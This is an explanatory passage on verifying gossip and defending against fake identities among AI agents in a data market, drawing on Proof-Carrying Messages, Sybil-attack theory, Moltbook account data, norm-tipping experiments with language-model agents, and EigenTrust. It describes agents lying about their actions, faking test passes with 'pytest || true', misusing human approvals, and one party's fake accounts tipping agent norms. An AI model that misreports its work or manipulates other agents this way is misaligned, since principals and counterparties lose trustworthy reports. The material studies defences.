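Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. Two extraction programs and two models processed the claims, and Raja deliberately damaged between 1 and 18 per cent of what each one handled. The system first graded these four narrators on about 30 per cent of the claims, then decided what to do with the remaining 14,001.

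The system quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected narrator, which confirms that the program applies the rule. But the narrator had damaged only about 15 per cent of its claims, so most of the quarantined claims were probably sound.

The system graded three of the four narrators correctly. It missed the worst one, which had damaged 18 per cent of its claims and was among the largest sources of errors. That narrator received no grade in any subject because too few of its claims had come up in the grading stage. The market would have this problem on a larger scale. If Ada grades 100 agents on five kinds of gossip, she has 500 grades to assign, and an agent that rarely gossips could mislead her for a long time.

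Other results were inconclusive. The system released no damaged claims, but it released only 4.8 per cent of all claims, because the content check returned no verdict on most real sentences. Raja had planned to compare its error rate with that of a simpler method when both released the same share of claims, starting at 20 per cent, but the system never reached that level. The comparison would have meant little anyway, because the simpler method relied on confidence scores that were unrelated to the damage.

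Looser grading rules raised the share of released claims to 10 per cent, but the system then graded none of the four narrators correctly. In separate tests of corroboration, a second chain raised the grade in all 104 cases where statements from two independent physics textbooks matched. Raja didn't use these books to test whether the system would also raise grades when it shouldn't.

Raja designed the system for cooperative programs that make mistakes, and excluded collusion. The market has a harder problem, because an agent can gossip accurately for a year and then lie about one competitor, and its good record would make the lie more convincing.

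### Evidence that travels with the message

Ada can use a signed chain to trace gossip back to Cy, and Cy's grade shows how often Cy has been right before. To check whether Cy is right this time, she needs evidence about the event. Ghosh designed Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM) to supply such evidence with the message.

Under PCM, an agent must ask the signer, the outside service that holds its keys, before using a tool, for example to run a program or fetch a web page. The signer records each request in a log that the agent can't write to. For important actions, another trusted program carries out the request and reports the result to the signer. When the agent later tells others what it did, it attaches the relevant log entries.

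The receiver checks the entries and labels each claim "proven", "unproven" or "failed". A claim backed only by the agent's word can be labelled "unproven" at best.

The checks must be strict about what an entry means. An agent that claims "the tests passed" must show that the trusted program ran one recognised test command and that the command succeeded. PCM rejects the command "pytest || true" because it reports success whether or not the tests pass. An agent could also label a harmless request "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and then cite the approval, so PCM requires entries that show what the person approved.

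Ghosh built a benchmark of 926 messages from real runs, 712 of which were lies. The table compares PCM with plain A2A and with models of six deployed protocols. Its columns show how many lies of three kinds a receiver would accept. The total also includes smaller groups, such as replayed messages.

| What the receiver checks | False claims (192) | Forged or misused evidence (265) | False authority (90) | All lies (712) |
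|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A: nothing | 192 | 265 | 90 | 712 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | 192 | 265 | 90 | 712 |
| uAgents: sender's signature and intended recipient | 192 | 265 | 90 | 702 |
| RFC 9421: signed web requests, with replay checks | 192 | 265 | 90 | 682 |
| SCITT: proof that records are in a log | 182 | 113 | 90 | 550 |
| Verifiable Intent: signed permission to pay | 146 | 208 | 26 | 509 |
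| AP2: signed permission to pay | 146 | 208 | 21 | 504 |
| PCM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Signatures alone catch few lies because a sender can sign its own lie. SCITT catches many forged records but has no rule for checking whether a genuine record supports the claim. Even a receiver that combined AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 would accept 365 of the lies. The ten lies that PCM accepted are the cases of outdated evidence mentioned earlier, such as a test that passed before someone broke the code.

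PCM labelled another 76 lies as unproven without rejecting them. If Ada ignored the label and acted on these messages too, she would be deceived by 86 lies, or 12 per cent. Of the 83 honest messages, PCM fully accepted 69, labelled 12 unproven and rejected 2.

Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark. The benchmark favours PCM because it tests the kinds of lies that PCM was built to catch. Ghosh also modelled the rival systems from their specifications, after seeing PCM's results. The two payment protocols rejected some lies only because the data set lacked certain details. Ghosh estimates that a fairer count would be 553 for AP2 and 559 for Verifiable Intent. These corrections leave a large gap between PCM and the rest.

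PCM works only if the signer can be trusted. Ghosh assumes that an attacker may fully control the agent but not the signer, and concedes that a compromised signer could fake anything. This assumption suits a company worried about someone hijacking its agent. But in the market, Cy's principal may itself want to harm Bo, and if it runs Cy's signer, it can produce whatever records it likes. Ada needs a signer that Cy's principal doesn't control, so both sides have to trust some third party.

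### Which gossip can carry evidence

The current version of PCM covers four claims: that a test passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a given website, and that it wrote a given file. All four are about the sender's own actions, but gossip is about someone else. Other evidence could support some of what Cy might say about Bo.

| What Cy says | Evidence it could attach | What remains open |
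|---|---|---|
| "Bo told Dee and me different things" | Two conflicting log entries that Bo signed under the same number | Why Bo did it |
| "Bo promised to deliver by 1 May" | The order with Bo's signature | Whether they later agreed on another date |
| "I paid Bo" | An attestation from the payment service | Which order the payment was for, unless the attestation names it |
| "Bo's file was damaged" | The file, with Bo's signature on its hash | Whether Bo later sent a good copy |
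| "Bo did not deliver" | A complete log of everything Cy received | Whether Bo delivered by another route |
| "Bo is untrustworthy" | Records of the events behind this opinion | Whether they justify it |
| "We do not deal with anyone who deals with Bo" | Signed statements from agents that support the rule | Whether they follow it, and how many parties they represent |

The most common complaint, that something didn't arrive, is among the hardest to prove. PCM can't prove an absence because senders choose which entries to show. Ghosh has designed an extension that would make an agent disclose every entry from a given point onwards. This could show that Cy's log contains nothing from Bo, but the file may still have arrived by a route that Cy's signer doesn't record.

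Sellers could instead be responsible for proving delivery. Buyers would sign a receipt for each data set, and a seller without a receipt would take the blame. But a dishonest buyer could take the data and refuse to sign, and if buyers had to sign first, a dishonest seller could keep the data. Preventing both would require a third party to hold the data until the buyer has signed.

To prove that Bo's file is damaged, Cy has to show other agents data that it may have no right to share. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre that announced its founding on 9 November 2026 with £2.4 million of British public money, is working on this kind of problem. According to CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, it wants agents to prove claims about organisations without disclosing confidential records or relying on trusted intermediaries. The centre hypothesises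 that such proofs would let agents reach agreements they otherwise couldn't. Ada would still have to trust whatever first recorded the data, because the proof wouldn't show whether the record was accurate.

An agent can prove the events behind a judgement, but not the judgement itself. Cy could prove that Bo delivered three of ten orders late, and Ada might still decide that this is good enough at Bo's prices. If Cy sends the records with its opinion, Ada can decide for herself.

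The best evidence about a normative claim would be a record of what other agents do. If Cy says that nobody deals with Bo's partners, a signed receipt for a recent trade with one of them disproves it. Supporting the claim is harder, since agents can sign the rule and then ignore it. Forty signatures would prove only that the holders of forty keys endorsed the rule, and one party could hold thirty of those keys.

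## One party posing as many, and fake support for a norm

A computer can generate thousands of key pairs in a few seconds, and a signature doesn't show whether two keys have the same owner. John Douceur of Microsoft Research introduced the term "Sybil attack" for exploiting this. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), he argued that without a central authority, one party can always pass as many, except under conditions that no large network is likely to meet.

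### What it takes to tell two parties apart

Douceur's model network favours the defenders, because every message reaches everyone within a known time and nobody can jam the network or forge a signature. If one party can pose as many even there, it can also do so in Ada's market.

Ada can learn that two names belong to different parties from an authority she trusts, from her own tests, or from agents she has already accepted. Without an authority, she has to start with tests. Two names can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something together that a single party couldn't do alone. Douceur suggests testing how much they can communicate, store or compute. In a computing test, Ada sends each name a random number $y$, and each has to find values $x$ and $z$ for which the hash of the three joined together,

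$$H(x \,|\, y \,|\, z),$$

ends in $n$ zeros when written in binary. The only known method is trial and error. If $n = 20$, finding an answer takes about a million attempts on average, but Ada can check it with a single hash.

Such a test limits how many agents Cy can pose as, but the limit rises with Cy's resources. If Cy's principal has 50 times the computing power of the weakest agent the market wants to admit, Cy can pass for 50 agents.

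Ada also has to test all names at once. If she tests one on Monday and another on Tuesday, Cy can use the same computer for both, and so pass for any number of agents. A test of storage is a partial exception, because Ada can give each name a large block of random data and keep asking for excerpts, so Cy can never free the space. But honest agents would also have to fill most of their storage with her data.

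Ada can't solve the problem by relying on agents she has already accepted. If she accepts any name that three accepted names vouch for, three accepted agents who collude can get her to accept as many invented names as they like. One agent with the resources to pass for three can do the same.

Even an agent with minimal resources can exploit this rule if honest agents test newcomers at different times. If there are 99 honest agents, it can show a different name to each group of three, so that three honest agents vouch for each of its 33 names. A market that could withstand dishonesty in a third of its names could then withstand it in only 1 per cent of its parties.

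Douceur concludes that a network without an authority has to meet three conditions to stop one party from posing as many. All parties need nearly equal resources, everyone has to test all names at the same time, and a newcomer needs more vouchers than there are dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur proves that attacks succeed when these conditions fail, but the claim that no large network can meet them is a judgement. That judgement seems to hold for AI agents, since some run on a laptop and others in a data centre, their principals can rent extra computers for the few minutes a test lasts, and new agents appear at all hours.

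Some systems that seem to work without an authority rely on one indirectly. A network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on the organisations that allocate those addresses. Douceur warns that an unrelated change, such as a privacy feature that lets computers vary their own addresses, can remove this kind of protection. Agents that identify one another by domain name depend on domain registries in the same way, but anyone can buy thirty domains and pose as thirty agents.

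### Whitewashing and the cost of distrusting newcomers

A party can also use its identities one after another. If Bo cheats a buyer and returns under a new key, other agents can't tell Bo from an honest newcomer. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999; journal version 2001) works out how this harms everyone else.

In their model, random pairs of players play a Prisoner's Dilemma each round. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full record of every name, but a player can take a new name at any time for free.

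If everyone trusts newcomers, cheating under a new name every round pays best. Friedman and Resnick's remedy is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer has to cooperate with established players, who cheat it with probability $q$. A player that cheats and changes its name gains 1 now but has to start again as a newcomer, which is worth less in the next round for two reasons. It meets an established player with probability $1-\alpha$ and may lose 2 by being cheated, and it gives up the chance to cheat newcomers itself, which is worth 1 each time. The total difference is

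$$2(1-\alpha)q + \alpha q = (2-\alpha)q.$$

The player is still in the market next round with probability $1-\alpha$, so dues deter cheating if

$$(1-\alpha)(2-\alpha)q \geq 1.$$

If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. Honest newcomers suffer as much as returning cheats, because nobody can tell them apart.

Because of this distrust, the group loses a share $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ of what full cooperation would bring. The loss is 5 per cent if a tenth of the players leave each round and 11 per cent if a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does noticeably better. The loss is modest in a market of long-lived agents but grows if principals launch a new agent for every few purchases.

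Dues can take forms other than cheating. Friedman and Resnick describe eBay sellers who wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before they send the goods. When people trade cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation sends first. Ada could ask an unknown seller to deliver before she pays.

The model assumes the public record is true, and Friedman and Resnick set aside whether players' reports are reliable. In the market, Cy could have its identities trade with one another and praise the results, so that each new name soon looks established. Some scoring rules limit how much such praise counts. A ban on rating oneself does little, since *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that operators on ERC-8004 can easily evade such a ban by opening a new wallet.

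### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

News reports about Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, often say that 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million accounts. The figures come from Wiz, a security company that found the site's database open to anyone at the end of January 2026. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* divides the number of registered agents by the roughly 17,000 entries in a table of owners to get an average of 88 agents per person.

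A typical owner didn't necessarily run 88 agents, since the site didn't limit how fast anyone could register accounts. According to NDTV, Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, wrote that his own agent had registered 500,000 of them. If the total includes these, his test produced a third of it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that Nagli also said he could register a million agents in minutes.

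Most accounts may have had no recorded owner. On 1 October 2026, Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents, but only 214,000, or 7.3 per cent, had a verified link to a human, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). If the share was the same in January, the 17,000 owners had about 6 agents each. The number of owners is also uncertain. A person claims an agent by confirming an email address and posting a code on the social network X, so someone with several X accounts can count as several owners.

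*Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports at least one sign of shared control in 3,734 (13.7 per cent) of 27,270 agents that had posted. The signs were identical posts, activity at the same times, numbered names such as those of seven "FloClaw" accounts, and agents replying to their own posts. In the largest case, 136 accounts posted 2,411 copies of the same command to create a digital token. These signs don't prove shared control, because unrelated operators may copy the same template, and an agent that replies to itself has no evident link to any other agent. The count may also miss some cases, since a careful operator would avoid all four signs.

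Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments, posting nearly all of them on 5 February. When several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four. But their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li concedes is evidence against this. Even with complete data on a quarter of a million posts, an outside observer couldn't be sure whether the four accounts were one party.

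An attacker can take over existing identities instead of creating new ones. The open database contained the access key of every agent on Moltbook, so anyone who found it could have posted as the best-known agents. Making newcomers earn trust does not protect against this.

### Fees, deposits and computing work

An entry fee replaces the newcomer's dues with money. It prevents whitewashing if the fee is more than Bo can gain by cheating once and starting again. But the same fee matters less to a rich party than to a poor one, and Friedman and Resnick show that even the best fee may keep out some poor players without deterring the richest from cheating.

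To prevent a Sybil attack, the fee has to make the whole set of identities cost more than the attack would earn. If 30 identities would win Cy's principal business worth $5,000, the fee would have to be at least $167 per identity, and every honest agent would have to pay it too. The fee is also a weaker deterrent if the market shares later fees equally among its members, because a party that already holds 30 of the 100 identities collects 30 per cent of those fees.

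A refundable deposit costs honest agents less than a fee, but it also costs attackers less. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, tying up $5,000 for a month would cost Cy's principal about $21. A deposit does little to deter attackers unless someone can confiscate it, and Friedman and Resnick prefer fees because confiscation requires a central authority. A program on a blockchain could confiscate deposits for offences that leave a proof, such as signing two conflicting log entries under the same number, but owning thirty keys leaves no such proof.

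Requiring computing work for each identity acts as a fee that nobody has to collect, but the fee is very low at any level honest agents can afford. If each identity has to work for ten seconds and renting a processor costs 5 cents an hour, thirty identities would cost Cy's principal less than half a cent. To raise that cost to $5,000, the market would have to make every agent keep a processor busy for more than four months.

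### One identity per person

A proof-of-personhood credential shows that its holder is a human being who has not already received one. Friedman and Resnick proposed an early version, "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An issuer checks each applicant's real identity and gives them at most one identifier per market or forum. Participants can still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those who do.

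The issuer doesn't have to know which identifier belongs to whom, because it can sign an identifier without seeing it. The toy RSA key from earlier, with public key (33, 3) and private key 7, shows how. Suppose a person's new public key has the hash 5. The person picks a secret number, 2, and computes $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer checks that the person hasn't had an identifier before, and signs the 7:

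$$7^7 \bmod 33 = 28.$$

The person divides 28 by the secret number and gets 14, which is the issuer's valid signature on 5. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so with keys of a realistic size it can't connect the person to the finished identifier. The issuer could still guess the connection from the timing if the person starts using the identifier right away.

This protects privacy but brings back a central authority for issuing identifiers. Everyone has to trust the issuer not to hand out extra identifiers, and Friedman and Resnick suggest regular audits. Competing issuers would have to share their lists of recipients, or one person could get an identifier from each. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that, in practice, checking for duplicates takes a manual or in-person procedure, and that someone has to find and revoke stolen identities. The scheme also assumes that people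 don't sell or lend their identifiers. Friedman and Resnick expected people to be reluctant to let others use their real identities, but someone who has no use for this market may be glad to sell theirs.

A rule of one agent per person would also ban a lot of legitimate activity. Cy's principal might use one agent to buy data, another to sell it and a third to answer customers. A company may need thousands of agents at busy times. Ada only needs to avoid mistaking them for separate parties. The market could let each principal run any number of agents, as long as they all carry the same identifier, so that Ada can count them as one party.

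Companies complicate this because they aren't people. A firm with 300 employees has only as much say as one student if it counts as a single party, but it can outvote everyone else if each employee counts. A parent company could also register 40 subsidiaries, each a separate legal entity with the same interests. Ada can use personhood credentials to check how many people signed a statement, but not how many of them work for the same employer.

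### Limits drawn from the social graph

Agents could also use the pattern of links between them to detect fake identities. A party can create any number of identities and link them to one another, but it needs honest agents to cooperate to link them to the rest of the market. If honest agents rarely vouch for fake identities, few links connect the fakes to honest agents, however many fakes there are.

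To use this, Ada can give 100 tickets to agents she trusts. Each agent keeps one ticket and passes the rest to others it trusts, and Ada counts only agents that hold a ticket. If two links lead from honest agents to Cy's identities and each carries five tickets, Ada will count at most ten of those identities, whether Cy has 30 or 30,000. This avoids the flaw in Douceur's vouching example, where a few accepted fakes could bring in any number of others.

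The method relies on links being hard to get. People usually vouch for others they know, but an agent may vouch for anyone after one successful purchase, so Cy could gain links by trading honestly in small amounts. Some links between agents are even weaker evidence of trust. On Moltbook, Li found that only 1.1 per cent of links between commenters were mutual, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks. In 86 per cent of cases, an agent first contacted another by replying to a new post in its feed. A graph of who replied to whom would therefore be almost useless for working out who trusted whom. The method also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because they have no links yet.

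### Why numbers matter more for norms

If thirty identities accuse Bo of not delivering order 81, Ada can ignore how many there are and look for a receipt. But if they tell her "we do not deal with anyone who deals with Bo", she needs to know how many separate parties they represent, because the evidence for a norm is the number of separate parties that follow it.

Fake support can also make a claim about a norm true. Thirty fake complaints don't change whether Bo delivered, but if honest agents believe that the market shuns Bo's partners, they may start to shun them for fear of being shunned themselves. The norm will then stay in force even if the fake identities disappear.

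The number of identities one party needs to change a convention depends on the critical mass, the share of a population that must persistently follow a new convention before the rest switch to it. A convention is a shared choice among options that would work equally well, such as which side of the road to drive on. Researchers usually study critical mass with the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Once a group has settled on a name, the researchers add committed agents that always pick a different one.

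Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested how groups of language model agents form naming conventions in a 2025 study in *Science Advances*. According to Neuroscience News' *AI's Spontaneously Develop Social Norms Like Humans*, groups of 24 to 200 agents settled on a shared name, although each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and didn't know it belonged to a group. Groups sometimes favoured a particular name even when the agents showed no preference individually. Small committed minorities could then switch the whole group to another name. The share of the group needed for this ranged from 2 to 67 per cent depending on the model, compared with 25 per cent in an experiment with people.

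### A dispute over what the models were doing

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that these results might come from the models' training data. When they gave a model the prompt from the experiment, its output identified a coordination game, described repeating a successful choice as the best strategy, and predicted rapid agreement. They also argued that agreement was trivial because the naming game's rules have agents keep the name that last matched.

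In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models treated the task as a two-player game. When asked whether they faced one opponent or a population, several models always answered one opponent. If agents had stuck to the first name that worked with one partner, different pairs would have stuck to different names, and the group would never have agreed. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents also abandoned a name they had all been using, though no committed agents were present, which a model reproducing a familiar outcome wouldn't do.

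The reply makes a good case that the models weren't reciting a known result. Its use of tipping as evidence against the objection is less convincing, because simulated agents that follow a few fixed rules can also be tipped. This matters little for Ada, since a group whose members merely copy their recent partners is just as easy to manipulate as one that reasons its way to a new convention. The more important doubt is whether agents would switch conventions as readily outside a game that openly rewards them for matching.

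### How the threshold depends on the alternative

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured the critical mass for every pair of names in several sets, including emotions, colours and letters. The critical mass often depended on the direction of the change. With a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3 per cent could switch a group from one emotion word to another, but switching it back took more than 63 per cent. Another pair was more balanced, at 21 and 29 per cent. In the most extreme case, the group abandoned one word for another without any committed agents, and no number of committed agents could reverse the change.

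An intermediate step can make a difficult switch easier. Cy's identities could first promote "ask Bo's partners for a deposit" and, once that has become normal, promote "shun Bo's partners". In the experiments, some two-step routes needed fewer committed agents at each step than the direct switch, and some reached names that no direct attempt could establish. Such routes were rare, and fewer than 10 per cent of routes through one intermediate needed fewer committed agents in total across both steps than the direct switch. But one party can reuse the same identities, so it only needs enough of them for the harder step.

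Committed agents often didn't have to stay until the end. When there were three names to choose from, withdrawing them early still worked in 66 to 84 per cent of the cases where a direct switch was possible. In 3 to 13 per cent of cases, the group ended up with a third name that nobody had promoted. In the market, Cy could therefore retire its identities before anyone investigated them, with some risk that the market would adopt a rule it hadn't promoted.

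These thresholds may not carry over to real markets. Flint and colleagues used four open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and every agent in a group ran on the same model. Agents were anonymous, remembered three encounters and couldn't discuss their choices. No name was worth more points than another, whereas Ada would lose good deals by shunning Bo's partners, so she should take more persuading. But Cy's identities could threaten to shun anyone who ignores their rule, whereas an agent in the naming game risks only a few points by not conforming.

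### Where the fake identities sit

In those experiments, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that met only their neighbours in a network. To make this affordable, they used recorded choices from four models, including GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, instead of running the models each time.

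In a network where a few agents had far more contacts than the rest, the median critical mass of committed agents was 16 per cent when they were placed at random, 3 per cent when they held the best-connected positions, and 35 per cent when they held the worst-connected ones. With most models, networks were easier to tip than groups in which everyone could meet, although networks of Llama agents were sometimes harder.

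The three figures are closer than they look. The best-connected 2.5 per cent of agents had about 55 contacts each, compared with an average of 8.6. They therefore made up about

$$0.025 \times \frac{55}{8.6} \approx 0.16,$$

or 16 per cent, of the partners that other agents met. The worst-connected 35 per cent had about 4 contacts each, which also comes to 16 per cent. This is a rough calculation from medians over many word pairs and models, but it suggests that the share of encounters matters more than the share of agents.

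Limiting the number of identities may not be enough, because a few accounts can still write many of the messages. On Moltbook, four prolific accounts made up 0.02 per cent of users but wrote 32 per cent of comments. Ada should count each party once, however often it speaks, and a market could limit how many messages each party sends.

### How many identities an attack needs

To make up a share $p$ of a market with $N$ honest agents, an attacker needs $k$ identities such that $k/(N+k) = p$, which gives

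$$k = \frac{pN}{1-p}.$$

The table shows the result for 100 honest agents, rounded up.

| Where the threshold comes from | Critical mass | Identities needed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek model, easy direction | 3% | 4 |
| Network, best-connected positions | 3% | 4 |
| Network, random positions | 16% | 20 |
| Experiment with people | 25% | 34 |
| Network, worst-connected positions | 35% | 54 |
| DeepSeek model, hard direction | 63% | 171 |

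For a threshold above one half, the attacker needs more identities than there are honest agents. At $167 each, 171 identities cost more than $28,000 but four cost $668, so a remedy that makes 171 unaffordable may do nothing to stop an attacker who needs only four. Flint and colleagues found that thresholds in small groups can vary considerably between runs, so a real market of 100 agents would also be less predictable than the table suggests.

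### What authenticating a norm would require

Even if every signature on a rule came from a different person, Ada would still have to find out whether the signers follow it and expect others to do so. She can't tell from behavior alone. If nobody trades with Bo's partners, the reason may be a norm or high prices. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, therefore asked agents privately what they thought others typically did and what they thought was acceptable. Twelve agents, in groups of four, played 20 rounds of a game about sharing. Each agent received 10 points per round and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. Each point put in the pot returned only 0.4 points to its giver but left the group as a whole 0.6 points better off.

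The agents' answers converged over time, but the agents agreed more closely on what was typical than on what was acceptable. Their answers also helped predict how they would change their contributions in the next round. After the experimenters disrupted the game, expectations recovered faster than behaviour. If Ada only asked agents about a norm, they might tell her it was in force while many were still breaking it.

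Asking also raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points, probably because agents saw their earlier answers when they made their next decision. If Ada asks many agents whether they shun Bo's partners, she may spread the rule she is trying to check. She should also let them say they have no view, an answer that one of the four models gave a quarter of the time when asked what was acceptable.

Whom she asks matters as much as what she asks, because if she listens to whoever contacts her, she will hear from Cy's identities first. She could instead choose ten agents at random from those that have completed expensive trades with her, which fake identities are unlikely to have done. If 60 per cent of such agents follow the rule, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that three or fewer of the ten do. So if all ten answer honestly and only three say they follow it, she has good evidence against a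 claim that most such agents do. But her trading partners may not be typical of the market, and Cy can pay for a few expensive trades if the stakes are high enough.

Agents can also lie about their expectations without penalty, so Ada should compare their answers with signed receipts for trades with Bo's partners. If she sees no such receipts from an agent, it may be following the rule, or it may just not have shown them.

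Even a perfect survey would describe only the present. If Cy's fake support persuaded other agents last month, most honest agents may now follow the rule, and Ada would be right to report that it is in force. To find out how the rule started, she would need dated records of its earliest supporters and a way to tell which of them were the same party.

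## Reputation scores that limit the gain from fake accounts

If Ada can't tell which accounts belong to the same party, she can still score agents in a way that gives extra accounts little influence. A plain average does not do this. Suppose four honest buyers rate Bo +1 and Cy, a competitor, rates Bo −1. Bo's average is

$$\frac{4-1}{5} = 0.6.$$

If Cy rates Bo from five accounts instead of one, the average drops to

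$$\frac{4-5}{9} \approx -0.11.$$

The median, or middle rating, is no safer. It stays at +1 after one false rating but falls to −1 after five.

### Computing an average by gossip

Agents can compute an average rating even if nobody collects the ratings. *Gossip-based aggregation of trust in decentralized reputation systems* (Bachrach, Parnes and colleagues, 2008) uses an algorithm called Push-Sum to do this. Each agent starts with its own rating of Bo, between 0 and 1, and a weight of 1. In every round, it keeps half of each number, sends the other half to a random agent, and adds whatever it receives. Its estimate of the average is its total rating divided by its total weight.

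Suppose Ada rates Bo 0.9, Dee rates Bo 0.6 and Eli rates Bo 0, so the average is 0.5. In the first round, Ada sends half her total and weight to Dee, while Dee and Eli each send half of theirs to Ada. Ada then holds a total of 0.75 and a weight of 1.5, so her estimate is 0.5. Dee holds 0.75 with a weight of 1, and Eli holds 0 with a weight of 0.5, so their estimates are still wrong. But the three totals still add up to 1.5 and the weights to 3, because agents only move these amounts between them. Further rounds bring every estimate close to 0.5, and the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

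Like the averaged opinions in Wu's simulation, Push-Sum's result doesn't record its sources, so Ada can't discount ratings from suspicious accounts. If 70 honest agents give Bo a 1 and Cy's 30 accounts give him a 0, Push-Sum correctly computes the average as 0.7.

Agents can also cheat during the calculation. If one adds a huge number to its total, everyone's estimate may rise above 1, which exposes the fraud. A subtler cheat resets its total in every round so that its own estimate is always 1. Bachrach and colleagues prove that this would eventually push everyone's estimate to 1, but that over $T$ rounds with $n$ agents it raises the average by at most $T/2n$ in expectation. For 100 agents and 20 rounds, that is 0.1. Stopping early keeps the increase small, but the bound assumes a single cheat. By the same reasoning, the bound for 30 cheating accounts would be 3, which has no effect because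 scores only range from 0 to 1.

### EigenTrust

Ada could instead give more weight to ratings from agents who have good reputations. This seems circular, since she needs everyone's reputation to work out anyone's. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina solved this problem for file-sharing networks in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003).

Each agent $i$ counts its good experiences with agent $j$ and subtracts the bad ones, treating a negative result as zero. It then divides each result by the sum of all its results to get $c_{ij}$, the share of its trust that goes to $j$. Because every agent's shares add up to 1, Cy can't gain influence by reporting a million good experiences with its own fake accounts.

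The calculation repeatedly passes trust along these shares:

$$t^{(k+1)} = (1-a)\,C^{T}t^{(k)} + a\,p.$$

Here $t^{(k)}$ lists every agent's score after $k$ rounds, and $C$ is the table of shares. The term $C^{T}t^{(k)}$ adds up the trust each agent receives, weighted by the givers' scores. The list $p$ contains some agents that the system trusts in advance, and the number $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much trust returns to them each round.

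Suppose Ada is the only pre-trusted agent and $a = 0.2$. She has had three good trades with Dee and one with Cy, so she gives Dee 0.75 of her trust and Cy 0.25. Dee trusts only Ada. All trust starts with Ada, and after one round she has 0.2, Dee has 0.6 and Cy has 0.2. The table compares the final scores when Cy also trusts only Ada with those when Cy and a fake account trust only each other.

| Account | Cy trusts Ada | Cy and a fake account trust each other |
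|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Dee | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Cy | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Fake account | – | 0.17 |

Cy nearly doubles its score, and its two accounts together hold 38 per cent of all trust. But adding more fakes would not increase this total. If $e$ is the trust that flows from honest agents to Cy's group in each round, the group's total settles at

$$\frac{1-a}{a}\,e = 4 \times 0.25 \times 0.385 \approx 0.38,$$

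however many accounts it contains.

The pre-trusted agents make this limit possible. If $a$ were 0, trust would flow into Cy's group and never leave, so the group would end up with all of it. The system also has to choose whom to trust, rather than spread $p$ evenly over all accounts. If 30 of 100 accounts were Cy's and trusted only one another, an even spread would give them at least 30 per cent of all trust.

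EigenTrust therefore needs a trust root. Kamvar and colleagues suggest using the network's designers and earliest users, and stress that none of them may belong to a malicious group. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues conclude in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021) that a system with pre-trusted agents isn't fully distributed.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network with 63 good agents, including three pre-trusted ones, and added malicious agents until they made up as much as 70 per cent of it. When the malicious agents didn't know one another at the start, EigenTrust kept bad downloads to about 10 per cent, mostly from good agents' mistakes. The simulations assumed that the network computed the scores correctly. In the proposed design, several agents compute each score and settle differences by majority vote, so a group with more than 40 per cent of the accounts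 could influence the results. Kamvar and colleagues think a group that large is unlikely without a Sybil attack, which they propose to prevent by charging for entry. EigenTrust thus limits what fake accounts gain by praising one another, but needs a separate defence to stop them from taking over the calculation.

### Why the score must depend on who is asking

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, call a reputation score symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between accounts and not on the accounts' names. They proved that no symmetric score can both rank some agents above others and stop agents from gaining rank through fake accounts.

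Suppose Dee ranks above Cy. Cy creates a fake version of every account in the market and copies the links between them, so that the fakes form a duplicate market. The fake Dee has the same position in the duplicate as the real Dee has in the original. A symmetric score must therefore rate them equally, and Cy now owns an account that ranks as high as Dee. Giving every agent the same score would prevent this, but Ada couldn't use the scores to tell agents apart.

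The argument fails if Ada measures how much trust reaches each agent from her own account. Cy can copy Dee and even Ada, but it can't create a link from the real Ada to the fake Dee, and trust that starts with the fake Ada doesn't count. Each observer is then her own trust root, so the agents in the market don't have to agree on a list of pre-trusted agents.

### Trust as a flow

Maximum flow is one way to compute such a score. It treats every link as a pipe that can carry a limited amount of trust. Suppose the links have these capacities.

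| From | To | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Dee | 10 |
| Ada | Eli | 6 |
| Dee | Cy | 4 |
| Eli | Cy | 3 |
| Cy | Each of its fake accounts | 1,000 |

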